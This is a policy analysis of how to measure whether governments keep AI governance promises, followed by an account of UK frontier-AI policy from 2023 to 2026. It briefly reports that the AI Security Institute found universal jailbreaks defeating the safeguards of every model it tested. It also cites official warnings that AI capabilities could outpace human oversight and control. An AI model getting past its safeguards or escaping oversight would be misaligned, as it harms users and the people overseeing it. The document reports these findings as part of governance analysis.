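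The OECD's Policy Navigator lists AI policies of every kind. It holds over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organisations, according to *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator*. Official contact points in each country submit and update entries with OECD analysts. This gives the Navigator far wider reach than either of the other datasets and makes it a sensible place to start a search, as Schwab's team did.

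The OECD's inventory is weak evidence of how strictly a country regulates. For example, the Navigator's entry for itself, *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025), gives a category, a start year of 2019, a status of "active" and a label of "non-binding", but its overview reads "To be determined". The label on legal force is useful, but there is no field for who has to do what. A database and a criminal statute each count as one initiative, so a government that publishes many strategies will have a long list. The contact points also work for the governments whose policies they describe, so a reader should check an entry against the original text before relying on it.

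A checklist of specific duties is a better shortcut for grading a country's rules. Casper and colleagues listed 15 things a government could do to learn more about AI risks, such as requiring developers to register frontier models, report incidents or commission independent risk assessments. They graded seven jurisdictions yes, partial or no on each one, with an asterisk for proposals. The EU had nine yeses and five partials. The United Kingdom had one yes, for its AI safety institute, and fourteen noes.

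The checklist is quick to use because the grader starts with a duty and checks whether a country imposes it. A law on deepfakes, for instance, cannot earn a mark for incident reporting. But the marks date from February 2025, so they miss everything since, including SB 53. The 15 items are also the checklist authors' own policy recommendations, so a government that disagreed with them would score badly without having broken any promise. To judge the gap between ambitions and policy, it makes more sense to keep the format and replace the items with what the government said it would do.

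### What the mapping leaves out

The EU's strong result partly reflects how Schwab's team designed their categories. They based their definition of general-purpose AI and their four areas partly on the EU's AI Act, along with OECD work and the G7's Hiroshima code, and a jurisdiction tends to do well when assessed against categories drawn from its own law. To reduce this bias, the researchers set a lower bar for systemic risk than the EU does and accepted narrower definitions from other countries, but they acknowledge that the bias remains. It affects the ranking more than the finding about legal force, because whether a text is binding does not depend on the categories used.

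The dataset also leaves out most laws that apply to everyone, such as data protection and equality law, because it includes them only if their text deals with general-purpose AI or harms specific to it. Other collections make a similar choice. The AGORA archive of AI laws covers documents that directly address AI, so it leaves out many relevant laws by design, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*. This scope suits a question about developer duties, but it would be unfair to use the same figures to argue that a country leaves AI unregulated.

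The data cover civilian government but not defence or national security. Governments often exempt these fields from their AI laws and may not publish the rules that replace them, so an outsider cannot tell a secret rule from no rule. A country that dealt with frontier AI mainly through its security services would therefore appear to have fewer rules than it does.

The team's coding method poses a smaller risk. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus to find candidate provisions and suggest codes for 471 of the 587 records, 98 of them from translated text. MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which used language models to classify about 1,000 governance documents, reports that the models tended to credit a document with covering a subject whenever it contained governance-related language. Such errors would make rules look more complete than they are. Schwab and her colleagues had a researcher check every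 field against the original before accepting a record, which should have caught most of them.

The data stop at 30 July 2026, so they do not include the clause on inspecting AI companies that British ministers tabled in October. They also cover only what the texts require, so a reader needs other evidence to judge compliance.

For countries that rely on cooperation with companies, the most important omission is voluntary industry commitments. The team left them out because companies have no mandate to govern, but made an exception for codes that help a signatory prove it has complied with an existing law. The rule is reasonable for a study of what governments require, but it excludes part of what Britain does. The dataset includes the AI Security Institute's published approach to evaluations as soft law, but omits the promises companies made at the Seoul summit and the voluntary arrangements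 under which they hand over models for testing.

A country record can add voluntary codes back as a separate entry under soft law, with the signatories named, because a code covers only the companies that sign it. Canada has a voluntary code for generative AI, but a Canadian expert told the researchers that it carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

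## Checking whether promises were kept and rules applied

After recording a country's promises and rules, an assessor still has to check whether the government kept the promises and whether anyone applies the rules. Doing this from scratch takes a long time. Published results can help, but they may not cover the promise being checked. For Britain, at least three accurate results don't show whether it has regulated the companies that build frontier AI, as Labour promised in 2024. University of Toronto researchers gave Britain 90% for carrying out its latest G7 promises, and an index of responsible AI placed it seventh out of 135 countries. Britain was also among the first to sign the Council of Europe's AI convention, in September 2024, but has not ratified it.

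### Scoring summit promises

The G7 Research Group in Toronto chooses 20 commitments after each G7 summit. Its volunteers then search public documents and news reports for what each G7 member did about them over roughly the next year. The latest report, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), covers June 2025 to June 2026.

A member gets +1 for fully complying with a commitment, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or acting against the commitment. The researchers average the 20 marks, then convert the result to a percentage by adding 1, dividing by 2 and multiplying by 100.

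For 2025, Britain scored +1 on 16 commitments and 0 on four. Its average was 16 ÷ 20 = 0.80, which converts to (0.80 + 1) ÷ 2 = 90%. For the 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, it scored +1 on 19 commitments and 0 on one, export controls. Its average was 0.95, or 97.5%, which Rudolph and MacKellar (2025) round to 98% in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*.

The conversion is generous, since a government that had started work on all 20 promises and finished none would score 50%. Britain's 90% for 2025 means it fully kept 80% of the promises the researchers looked at.

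They looked at only a small share of what the leaders had promised, as the last three rounds show.

| | Hiroshima, 2023 | Apulia, 2024 | Kananaskis, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments made | 653 | 469 | 148 |
| Commitments assessed | 20 (3%) | 20 (4%) | 20 (14%) |
| Britain's marks | 18 full, 2 partial | 19 full, 1 partial | 16 full, 4 partial |
| Britain's score | 95% | 98% | 90% |
| Average for all members | 96% | 92% | 80% |
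| AI commitments assessed | None | Equal opportunities at work | Small firms; energy |

The group picks the 20 promises to reflect the breadth and focus of the summit's agenda, so they are not a random sample, and Britain's 90% score can't be assumed to hold for the other 128 promises from Kananaskis. The set also changes every year. Britain's score fell by eight points between 2024 and 2025, but the average for all members fell by twelve, which suggests that the later promises were harder to keep or the year was worse for everyone.

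### The AI promises that were assessed

Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* counts 33 technology commitments by G7 leaders in 2024 and 70 in 2025. Nearly 30 of the 2024 commitments and about 47 of the 2025 ones were on AI. The researchers assessed one of the AI commitments from 2024 and two from 2025.

The 2024 commitment was to work to ensure that AI "fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities in the world of work". Britain and the United States both scored +1, though the United States had repealed its main executive order on AI safety during the same twelve months. In 2025 the leaders promised to sustain investment in programmes that help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI, and to adopt AI in energy systems and supply chains. Britain scored +1 on the small-firms commitment and 0 on the energy one. None of these commitments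 required governments to impose safety rules.

At the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, G7 leaders asked their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for AI developers that October. The leaders' communiqué also contained a pledge to "advance international discussions" on AI governance, according to IEU Monitoring (2023). *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report* (Hazra and Bisagni, 2024) assessed 20 commitments, but neither the request nor the pledge was among them. The nearest was a commitment to "seek to increase trust across our digital ecosystem", for which Britain got +1.

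The G20 Research Group, a sister group at Toronto, assessed the G20 leaders' promise to promote cooperation and "further discussions on international governance for AI" in its *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024). A government could plausibly keep that promise by attending meetings.

Britain nonetheless has the best record in the G7 on digital commitments. The Toronto group has assessed 22 of them over the years, and Scott puts Britain's compliance at 90%, against an average of 74%. This is evidence that British governments keep this kind of summit promise, but it is not evidence about AI safety rules, which the three latest rounds did not cover.

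### Whether easy promises explain high scores

A high score may also mean that the promises required very little. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They were responding to scholars such as Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who had observed that states keep most of their treaty obligations most of the time and concluded that punishment matters little. The Chayeses argued that states usually fall short because the text is ambiguous, they lack the capacity, or the change takes time, so advice and practical help should work better than sanctions.

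Downs and his co-authors accepted that compliance was high but drew a different conclusion. They defined the depth of an agreement as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If an agreement is shallow, nobody gains much by cheating, so states will comply even if no one enforces it. As an agreement gets deeper, each government gains more from breaking it while the others keep it, and only the threat of a larger punishment will keep them complying. Governments that do not want to face such punishments will therefore tend to choose shallow agreements. On this account, high compliance without enforcement reflects which promises governments chose to make, and does not show that they would keep demanding ones.

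This argument is a reason to ask what a government would have done anyway. The 2025 promise on small firms was to "sustain" investment, so a country that already had a programme could comply by leaving it unchanged. Members scored lowest that year, averaging 31%, on a promise to develop a roadmap for standards-based markets in critical minerals, with criteria setting a minimum threshold. That promise required the governments to produce something new together. One commitment cannot prove a pattern, but Downs and his co-authors would have predicted this result.

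Other political scientists have tested whether signing an agreement changes what governments do. Beth Simmons (2000) studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules, under which members give up restrictions on payments for trade and other current transactions. She found that governments that had accepted the article were less likely to impose such restrictions, which suggests that the legal commitment restrained them. Jana von Stein (2005) replied that these governments already differed from those that had not accepted it, and that the effect shrank greatly once she allowed for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins (2005) then compared signatories with similar non-signatories and still found an effect. The selection problem that Downs and his co-authors raised is real, but it probably doesn't explain the whole effect. G7 promises are a harder case than Article VIII because they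 are political commitments with no legal force.

Another reply is that shallow agreements can become deeper. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer asked states for little beyond research and cooperation, but two years later it led to the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. This is a good reason not to dismiss an early declaration. But the AI summits have so far moved the other way, from a declaration on catastrophic risk at Bletchley to one in New Delhi that does not mention safety.

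The Toronto researchers' main scores do not include the penalty for weak wording that they applied in one analysis of the 2025 summit. Anyone quoting those scores should first check how much each of the 20 promises asked for.

### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The G7 scores cover only what leaders promised at a summit. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) covers government policy on AI more broadly, including whether governments act on it. Researchers in each of 135 countries filled in questionnaires, with up to 382 questions in total, about developments from 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025. They had to support their answers with public evidence, and reviewers checked the results. The project identified 376 government frameworks, including laws, strategies and guidelines.

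Countries score from 0 to 100, and the average is about 35. AI policy counts for 60% of the score and covers 17 subjects, from children's rights to public procurement. Work by civil society organisations, such as campaign groups, counts for 10%. The remaining 30% is for "enabling conditions" such as the rule of law, cybersecurity and low-carbon energy, for which the researchers used other organisations' data. They then reduce the score of any government they found using AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to rights, such as for mass biometric surveillance.

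Britain's score can be worked out from the published figures.

| Part of the score | Britain's mark | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy | 70.70 | 60% | 42.42 |
| Civil society engagement | 54.44 | 10% | 5.44 |
| Enabling conditions | 81.56 | 30% | 24.47 |
| Total before the penalty | | | 72.33 |
| Total after the penalty (× 0.93) | | | 67.27 |

The multiplier of 0.93 applies to governments with two documented categories of unacceptable use. Britain still came seventh, behind Norway, Italy, Ireland, France, the Netherlands and Germany. The British Foreign Office helped fund the index, but there is no sign that this led to lenient scoring.

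About a third of Britain's points before the penalty come from enabling conditions that have little to do with AI rules. Kosovo scores zero on AI policy but 18.59 overall, almost entirely from such conditions, and ranks above more than 30 other countries.

The researchers acknowledge that the penalty may also lower the scores of open countries, because outsiders can find more to report there. The Netherlands, whose government publishes a register of its own algorithms, would have come first without the penalty, but it received the maximum reduction and dropped to fifth. That maximum is 10%, so even a government that uses AI for severe repression loses little.

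### How much of the policy is carried out

Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases where a framework was active, with rates of 66% in the Global North and 45% in the Global South. Each case is one country on one subject, so a country with frameworks on both gender and procurement counts as two cases, and the 55% is not the share of countries that implement their policies.

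The bar for implementation is also low, since one related government initiative is enough. Seventy countries had run training courses or workshops, while only 28 had an independent oversight body and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation. The report later gives the last two figures as 29 and 25. A workshop for civil servants is a reasonable first step, but it falls far short of a regulator investigating a company. The researchers may have missed some enforcement that left no public trace, but the share of cases in which an authority enforces anything is probably still well below 55%.

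The report also gives two figures for how many governments have made some commitment to responsible AI. In a foreword, Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, puts it at "some 126", while the main text has 128. The country scores support 128, because seven of the 135 countries score zero on AI policy: Afghanistan, Burundi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Kosovo, Liberia, South Sudan and Tunisia. A country can be counted among the 128 with a very low score, as Cameroon is with 0.61 out of 100 on AI policy.

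### What seventh place leaves out

The index covers responsible AI in general, so a country can rank high because of subjects that have little to do with frontier models. Britain scores highest in labour and skills, at 78.26. It is also one of only 15 countries with both a policy and a government initiative on buying AI for the public sector.

The part of the index closest to AI safety, "trust and safety", covers security, impact assessments, redress for people harmed, and AI-generated misinformation and violence. Britain scores 66.01 there, below every EU member in the index, the lowest of which is Romania at 68.03. Much of the difference comes from EU law, which the researchers counted as binding in each member state.

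Even this part measures more than duties on developers. Japan ranks 24th although it has no binding provision on general-purpose AI, according to Schwab's team, while South Korea, which has a statute with duties for developers, ranks 37th. Timing may explain some of this, as the Korean act took effect in January 2026, after the period the data cover. But the index also includes so many other things that a country can regulate frontier developers and still rank below one that does not.

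Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was more critical of Britain. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026, the committee of MPs and peers called the legal landscape "patchy and confused". It found that no single body coordinates regulation and that the law "does not target those who actually create and shape the systems". Both assessments can be right, because Britain can rank seventh by doing more than most of a field whose average score is 35 and still have laws that the committee considers inadequate.

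### Signing and ratifying the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and includes Britain. Its Framework Convention on AI commits governments to keep the use of AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Counting the governments that have accepted it is simpler than scoring policies, as long as the count separates signatures from ratifications. A government that signs a treaty is expected not to undermine its purpose, but the treaty's duties bind it only after it ratifies and the treaty enters into force.

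The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories to its AI convention after Albania signed on 15 June. The entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's online Treaty Database still listed 21 signatories in late October and only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU counts as one signatory, so the total understates how many countries the convention would cover.

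The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention*. Only the EU has ratified it, and the EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, including all three from members. It would take effect about three months after that, as Eunews reported when the first governments signed, and until then it binds nobody, including the EU.

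Britain signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. To ratify it, the government must lay it before Parliament, and British governments normally make any changes to domestic law that a treaty requires before ratifying. In February 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, quoted a minister's praise for the convention, called the praise "fine words", and asked ministers when they would ratify and how they planned to implement it (Hansard, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026). Eight months later Britain was still listed as having signed but not ratified.

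Canada, Japan, Switzerland and the United States have also signed the convention without ratifying it. Doughty Street Chambers, a group of barristers, thought the United States might never ratify because any administration has difficulty getting a treaty approved. The numbers fit the argument about shallow promises. Ninety-one governments and organisations endorsed the nonbinding New Delhi declaration, 21 signed the convention, and one has agreed to be bound by it. The comparison is rough because, until the convention takes effect, only Council of Europe members and those who helped draft it can sign.

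Ratification would not necessarily give Britain rules for frontier developers either. The convention applies fully to public authorities, but each party can choose whether to apply the convention's principles to private companies directly or address the risks they create through other appropriate measures. Norway and the EU have declared that they will apply the principles to companies, the EU through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures. Britain has made no declaration. It could choose the looser option, ratify, and still have no statute aimed at the companies Labour promised to regulate.

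### Comparing the verdicts on Britain

The results belong in different parts of the country record, and some do not belong there. A G7 score is relevant only if the commitment assessed is the same as the promise on record, and none of the commitments assessed for Britain is. The convention needs its own entry on the promise line, as "signed September 2024, not ratified". For now, it adds nothing to the legal force of British rules.

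The most useful part of the index is the evidence behind its ranking, which the researchers publish for each country and subject. An assessor can look up the findings on safety and security in Britain and check whether they include an authority that has acted against a company. For frontier developers, the entry should be "no binding duty to apply", because "not applied" would wrongly suggest that a regulator had neglected a duty to enforce.

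The table also includes the mapping of binding provisions and the direct comparison of Labour's pledge with the law, both from earlier steps. Only the last row tests a promise about frontier AI developers, and that check needs no score.

| Measure | Verdict on Britain | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| G7 compliance score | 98% for the 2024 summit, 90% for 2025 | Did Britain act on 20 selected summit promises, none of them about AI safety rules? |
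| Global Index on Responsible AI | 67.27 out of 100, seventh of 135 countries | How developed is Britain's overall approach to responsible AI compared with other countries'? |
| Council of Europe convention | Signed in September 2024, not ratified by late October 2026 | Has Britain accepted binding international duties on AI? |
| Mapping of provisions by Schwab's team | 12 binding provisions, no duty on developers to assess risks or test models | What does British law require on general-purpose AI, and from whom? |
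| Labour's 2024 pledge compared with the law | No binding regulation of the companies building the most powerful models by December 2026 | Has the government done what it promised voters? |

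## The United Kingdom from 2023 to 2026

Britain has kept most of the summit promises that researchers have scored, but it has no law specifically for the companies that build frontier AI. Rishi Sunak's government decided in 2023 to rely on existing regulators and to test models before legislating. Keir Starmer's promised a law and kept postponing it. Andy Burnham's, in office since July 2026, wants other countries to agree on principles before Parliament considers a bill.

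### The 2023 white paper

On 29 March 2023 Sunak's government published a white paper called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It listed five principles: AI should be safe and secure, companies should be open about how they use it, it should treat people fairly, someone should be accountable for it, and people should be able to contest its decisions. Existing regulators would apply these principles in their own fields, such as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for personal data and the Financial Conduct Authority for banks. Ministers created no AI regulator and proposed no immediate law. They expected to require regulators by law to take account of the principles later on, but had not done so when they lost office in July 2024.

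The argument for this approach is reasonable. A model that drafts marketing emails can do little harm, but the same model can do a great deal when it advises a hospital on drug doses, and a health regulator is better placed than a general AI authority to know what might go wrong there. Officials can also rewrite guidance faster than Parliament can amend a statute. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, written by lawyers, says the government justified its plan by citing flexibility, agility and innovation. When the lawyers first reviewed the plan in 2023, they wondered whether businesses would face uncertainty and inconsistent rules, and whether some problems would fall between regulators.

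The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies data and AI, looked for such gaps in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023). It found that no regulator comprehensively monitored recruitment, an uneven network of bodies oversaw policing and education, and nobody directly regulated central government departments' use of AI. The five principles had no obvious enforcer in those areas.

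In *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (2023), Huw Roberts, Alexander Babuta, Jessica Morley and colleagues examined whether the white paper suited the government's ambitions. They did not object to its basic design, and thought that leaving AI to sector regulators could produce rules that fitted each context. But they were concerned that central government was increasingly trying to promote innovation by weakening checks, that Westminster was at odds with the devolved nations, and that Britain's success would depend on decisions made elsewhere, above all in the European Union. If ministers did not deal with these problems, they argued, the country risked becoming a "reluctant follower" in AI governance instead of a global leader.

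That forecast has turned out partly right. British companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU have to comply with an act that Britain had no vote on. But Roberts and colleagues assessed a scheme of regulators and principles, and Britain later earned most of its international standing through a state laboratory for testing models, which was outside that scheme.

### Testing before legislating

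A week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said at the Royal Society that only the companies building AI were testing its safety, and that governments should not rely on them "marking their own homework". His government had just published its analysis of the risks, including an assessment by the intelligence services. The risks included criminals using AI for fraud and cyberattacks, terrorists using it to build chemical or biological weapons, and, in the most extreme and unlikely case, people losing control of it altogether. Even so, he said, Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He called this a point of principle because he believed in encouraging innovation, and he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for a technology they did not yet understand.

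In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced that like-minded governments and AI companies had agreed to test new models together before release. The countries present also agreed to nominate experts to a panel, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, that would report on the state of AI science. Sunak modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and the Bengio panel's reports have continued through three changes of host.

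The testing agreement did not fully solve the problem he had described, because it gave governments no right to see the companies' models. Governments would now check the companies' work, but only if a company chose to hand over a model.

In February 2024 ministers responded to comments on the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* in a document with the same title. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, described Britain's "AI leadership role" largely in terms of research. She wanted the country to lead on defences against malicious uses of AI and on internet infrastructure suited to AI agents. Ministers also accepted in the response that every country would eventually have to legislate, once it understood the risks better. From then on, Conservative ministers disagreed with advocates of a law mainly about timing.

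### Labour's postponed bill

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Ministers at first had a modest law in mind. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that he would legislate within the next year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding, and that he would give the institute more independence from government. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had intended to publish a short bill before Christmas requiring companies to give the institute their large models for testing, but that it would not reach Parliament before the summer.

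| Date | Where the bill stood |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | The King says ministers will "seek to establish" legislation |
| November 2024 | Kyle expects a law within the next year |
| February 2025 | A short bill planned for late 2024 slips to the summer at the earliest |
| June 2025 | Ministers set the short bill aside to prepare a wider one that also covers copyright |
| December 2025 | Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, expects no overarching AI bill in the next session |
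| May 2026 | The King's Speech contains no AI bill |
| November 2026 | Burnham says common international principles should come before a national bill |

Each postponement had its own explanation, and ministers never announced that they had given up the pledge. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) blamed "competing priorities" and asked Labour to honour its manifesto. It also went further than the manifesto, proposing that Parliament ban the pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, and that the AI Security Institute enforce the ban.

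The short bill was probably the easiest version to pass. It would have applied to a handful of companies, most of which had already promised to do what it required. Ministers gave it up for a larger bill that was harder to agree on, and neither became law.

While the bill was delayed, Kyle narrowed the institute's remit. In February 2025 he renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, but no new legal powers.

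### The AI Security Institute's money, work and access

The institute is well funded for its kind. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press story in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That puts the British figure at around $80 million. The Prime Minister's Office said in November 2026 that the latest Budget had added £500 million to the £200 million from the last Spending Review. The new money has to pay for cyber defences that use AI and for the protection of councils, hospitals and schools, as well as for tests of frontier models. It did not give the institute's share, so the £500 million is not a figure for the institute's budget.

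The institute has used the money to build tools as well as to run tests. In 2024 it released Inspect, free software for evaluating models. Late that year the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) presents results from tests of more than 30 models, information that few governments could have produced themselves. The institute's staff found universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably defeat a model's safeguards, in every system they examined, though newer safeguards took much longer to break.

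The institute's access to models still depends on the companies' cooperation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* describes the institute as having no statutory power and dealing with developers voluntarily. While Burnham was prime minister, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey raised the report in the House of Commons, and Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep people safer. If the report is right, Anthropic broke no law, but the short bill of 2024, as the Guardian described it, would have required the company to hand over the model.

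Companies can also limit what outsiders learn from tests. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Liam Byrne, a Labour MP who chairs a select committee, recounts complaining to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Byrne asked whether the laboratories would go along with the government's principles. Burnham answered that the principles came from conversations with the laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some people at the laboratories thought governments needed to intervene. This suggests that the companies may accept rules, but it is not a commitment from any of them.

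The institute's place in government is also informal. Parliament never passed an act setting out its functions, so ministers can move it, rename it or change its remit without legislation, as Kyle did in 2025. The web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) describes the institute as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Burnham had broken up four months earlier.

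### What existing regulators do

Most enforcement of British law on AI comes from the regulators that the white paper relied on, not from the institute. In October 2023 the ICO sent a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap, the owner of Snapchat, because it suspected that the company had not properly assessed the privacy risks of its chatbot, My AI, especially to children. Snap revised its assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty. The ICO used its existing powers to change the company's behaviour, as the government intended in the white paper.

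The case also shows the limit of the method. My AI ran on technology from OpenAI, but the ICO's case was against Snap, which had offered the chatbot to the public. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that British law as a whole applies to AI mainly when someone deploys it. No regulator can require a test before a model's release or stop a release it considers too dangerous. The Competition and Markets Authority did examine AI developers' partnerships with larger technology companies, including OpenAI's with Microsoft, but its concern was competition.

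Not all regulators want a new law. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* notes that the ICO told the committee AI posed complex challenges to privacy, but did not consider them "insurmountable under the current legislation". This is good evidence that data protection law can cope with AI's effects on privacy. It has no bearing on whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because the ICO has no duties in that area.

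### Burnham's first months

AI was a minor subject for Burnham when he took over from Starmer. Manthorpe made inquiries shortly before the change of prime minister and concluded in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham and his team did not ignore AI, but were trying to fit it into their other plans and did not see it as a priority in itself.

His early decisions match that account. He disbanded the science and technology department. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported in July that peers had used an urgent question to press the government on its funding and strategy for AI and science. He gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table, but later told MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to do so, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He also set up an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance,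 a former government chief scientific adviser. In the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, Narayan said the taskforce would use AI to boost growth, strengthen public services and create opportunities around the country, but did not mention rules for developers among its tasks.

By September, Burnham was promising to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency, and on 30 November he described the risks in terms that no British prime minister had used before. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) collects reactions to the change. The Financial Times described a "steep" learning curve. Tom Ough, writing for UnHerd, gave Burnham some credit for changing his mind but thought the delay reflected poorly on him.

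### Calls for an AI bill in autumn 2026

Pressure for a law was growing in Parliament before Burnham changed his tone. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill covering every sector. The committee wants the law to sort AI systems by risk, with light duties for harmless ones and heavier duties for dangerous ones, and to give a single regulator the power to enforce them. It proposes banning certain uses, such as subliminal techniques and inferring people's emotions, after a public consultation on the details. It also proposes banning the development of very powerful systems such as artificial superintelligence.

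Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, accused the government of lacking urgency. TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*, from the Turkish public broadcaster, reports his argument that a government that waits and sees in such a fast-moving sector notices growing risks late and does not develop the capacity to deal with them. But Sobel also said that nowhere in the world had an approach fit for purpose. That is as much a defence of ministers as a criticism, since Britain has no finished model to copy and its weakness is not unusual.

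The government replied to the committee on 20 November and has not introduced the bill that it asked for.

Backbenchers have tried to legislate without waiting for ministers. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill in the House of Lords in November 2023 to create an AI authority, and reintroduced it in 2025 after the election had ended its progress. An Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill followed in autumn 2026, which lawyers writing on Mondaq describe as the latest in a series of private members' bills aimed at curbing or controlling AI development. Private members' bills seldom become law unless the government makes time for them, so until Parliament passes them they belong in the notes to the country record as evidence of demand for legislation, not among its domestic instruments.

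The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has a better chance of becoming law because it is a government bill. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it tightens the security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT, and requires these organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These measures don't concern the safety of AI models, but the October clause, which ministers tabled as an addition to the bill, would let them inspect AI companies and test their products.

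They announced a separate amendment on 30 November, after a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits, offline. According to the Liaison Committee transcript *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. He said he had seen no evidence that they had taken personal data, and that payments were continuing. The amendment would commit the government to a review of whether its own services should come under the bill. The DWP would remain outside the new security rules at least until that review ended. In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute had identified a similar gap in the supervision of central government.

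The October amendment would give ministers their first statutory power to examine a developer's models, although this is narrower than Labour's pledge. Companies would have to cooperate with inspections, but the clause as reported would not require them to assess risks, meet a safety standard or report incidents outside inspections. The November amendment, on government services, would place no duty on AI developers.

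### The Manchester Compact

Burnham gave evidence on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the other select committees. The day before, he received a letter from Henry de Zoete, the director of the AI Security Institute, and Nate Burnikell, its director of research. Self (2026) quotes the letter at length in *Burnham*. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They knew of no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

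Burnham read parts of the letter aloud and proposed that G20 countries agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, built on four guardrails.

People should keep control of AI, which means being able to tell when a system is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and Burnham suggested they might work inside the laboratories. AI should serve the public good, and its most dangerous abilities should be kept from people who would misuse them.

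Britain's claim to lead has a more definite timetable than most. The AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Leaders will then meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham acknowledged the world could not wait that long to act. In the meantime, he has asked companies to be transparent and has offered them and other governments the institute's help with testing.

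The compact fills four of the six fields used for promises, with a named speaker, a clear audience, an act and a date. It does not specify its legal form or who would be bound. A compact among governments could commit each to pass laws for developers, or it could record principles that developers are free to ignore. The United States, a G20 member, is a particular obstacle. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

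The gap between Britain's ambitions and its domestic AI policy is currently clearest in the difference between what Burnham wants other countries to accept and what he has proposed to Parliament. Parliament could require any company that offers a frontier model in Britain to report serious incidents and admit independent inspectors without the G20's permission. But Burnham told MPs that common principles should come before a national bill. The statement his office published the same afternoon committed the government to passing the cyber security bill and did not mention an AI bill.

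### The case for the British approach and the replies to it

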